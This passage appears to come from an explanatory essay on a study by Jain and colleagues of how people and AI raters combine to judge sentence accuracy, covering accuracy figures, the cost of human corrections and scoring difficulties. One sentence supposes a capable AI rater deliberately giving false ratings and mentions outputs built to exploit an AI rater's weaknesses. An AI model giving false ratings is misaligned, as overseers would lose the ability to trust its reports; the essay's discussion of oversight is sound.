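Jain and colleagues' results support some optimism. The AI was more accurate than people overall, but adding people's judgments to its ratings improved accuracy further. People also got better with practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. Better models should also find better evidence for people to use.

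The same study supports the view that the human contribution is shrinking. People improved the result on only 15% of the sentences, and by the later round the AI's evidence no longer made them significantly more accurate. Showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Correcting the AI's mistakes took nearly two hours of work per mistake. At the reported speed, about six ratings for each of the 280 sentences took roughly 120 hours and removed a net total of about 67 mistakes. If the AI improves and has low confidence less often, people will be able to help on fewer sentences.

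How much an AI assistant can help people check images depends on whether they can recognise an error once it is pointed out. Almost anyone can read "oat milk" on an enlarged carton, so a good assistant could keep ordinary annotators useful for a long time. But enlarging a scan doesn't teach them to recognise a tumour, and even a specialist may not be able to identify one from the image. Jain and colleagues also give reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate. People may be harder to fool with outputs designed to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses, and a capable AI rater might deliberately give false ratings.

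Measuring the human contribution will become harder. Jain and colleagues scored both people and AI against labels from especially careful human raters, and they expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. If the AI is right and those raters are wrong, the scoring penalizes the AI and rewards people who repeat the raters' mistake. Planted errors avoid this problem because the team knows the right answer in advance, but they cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.
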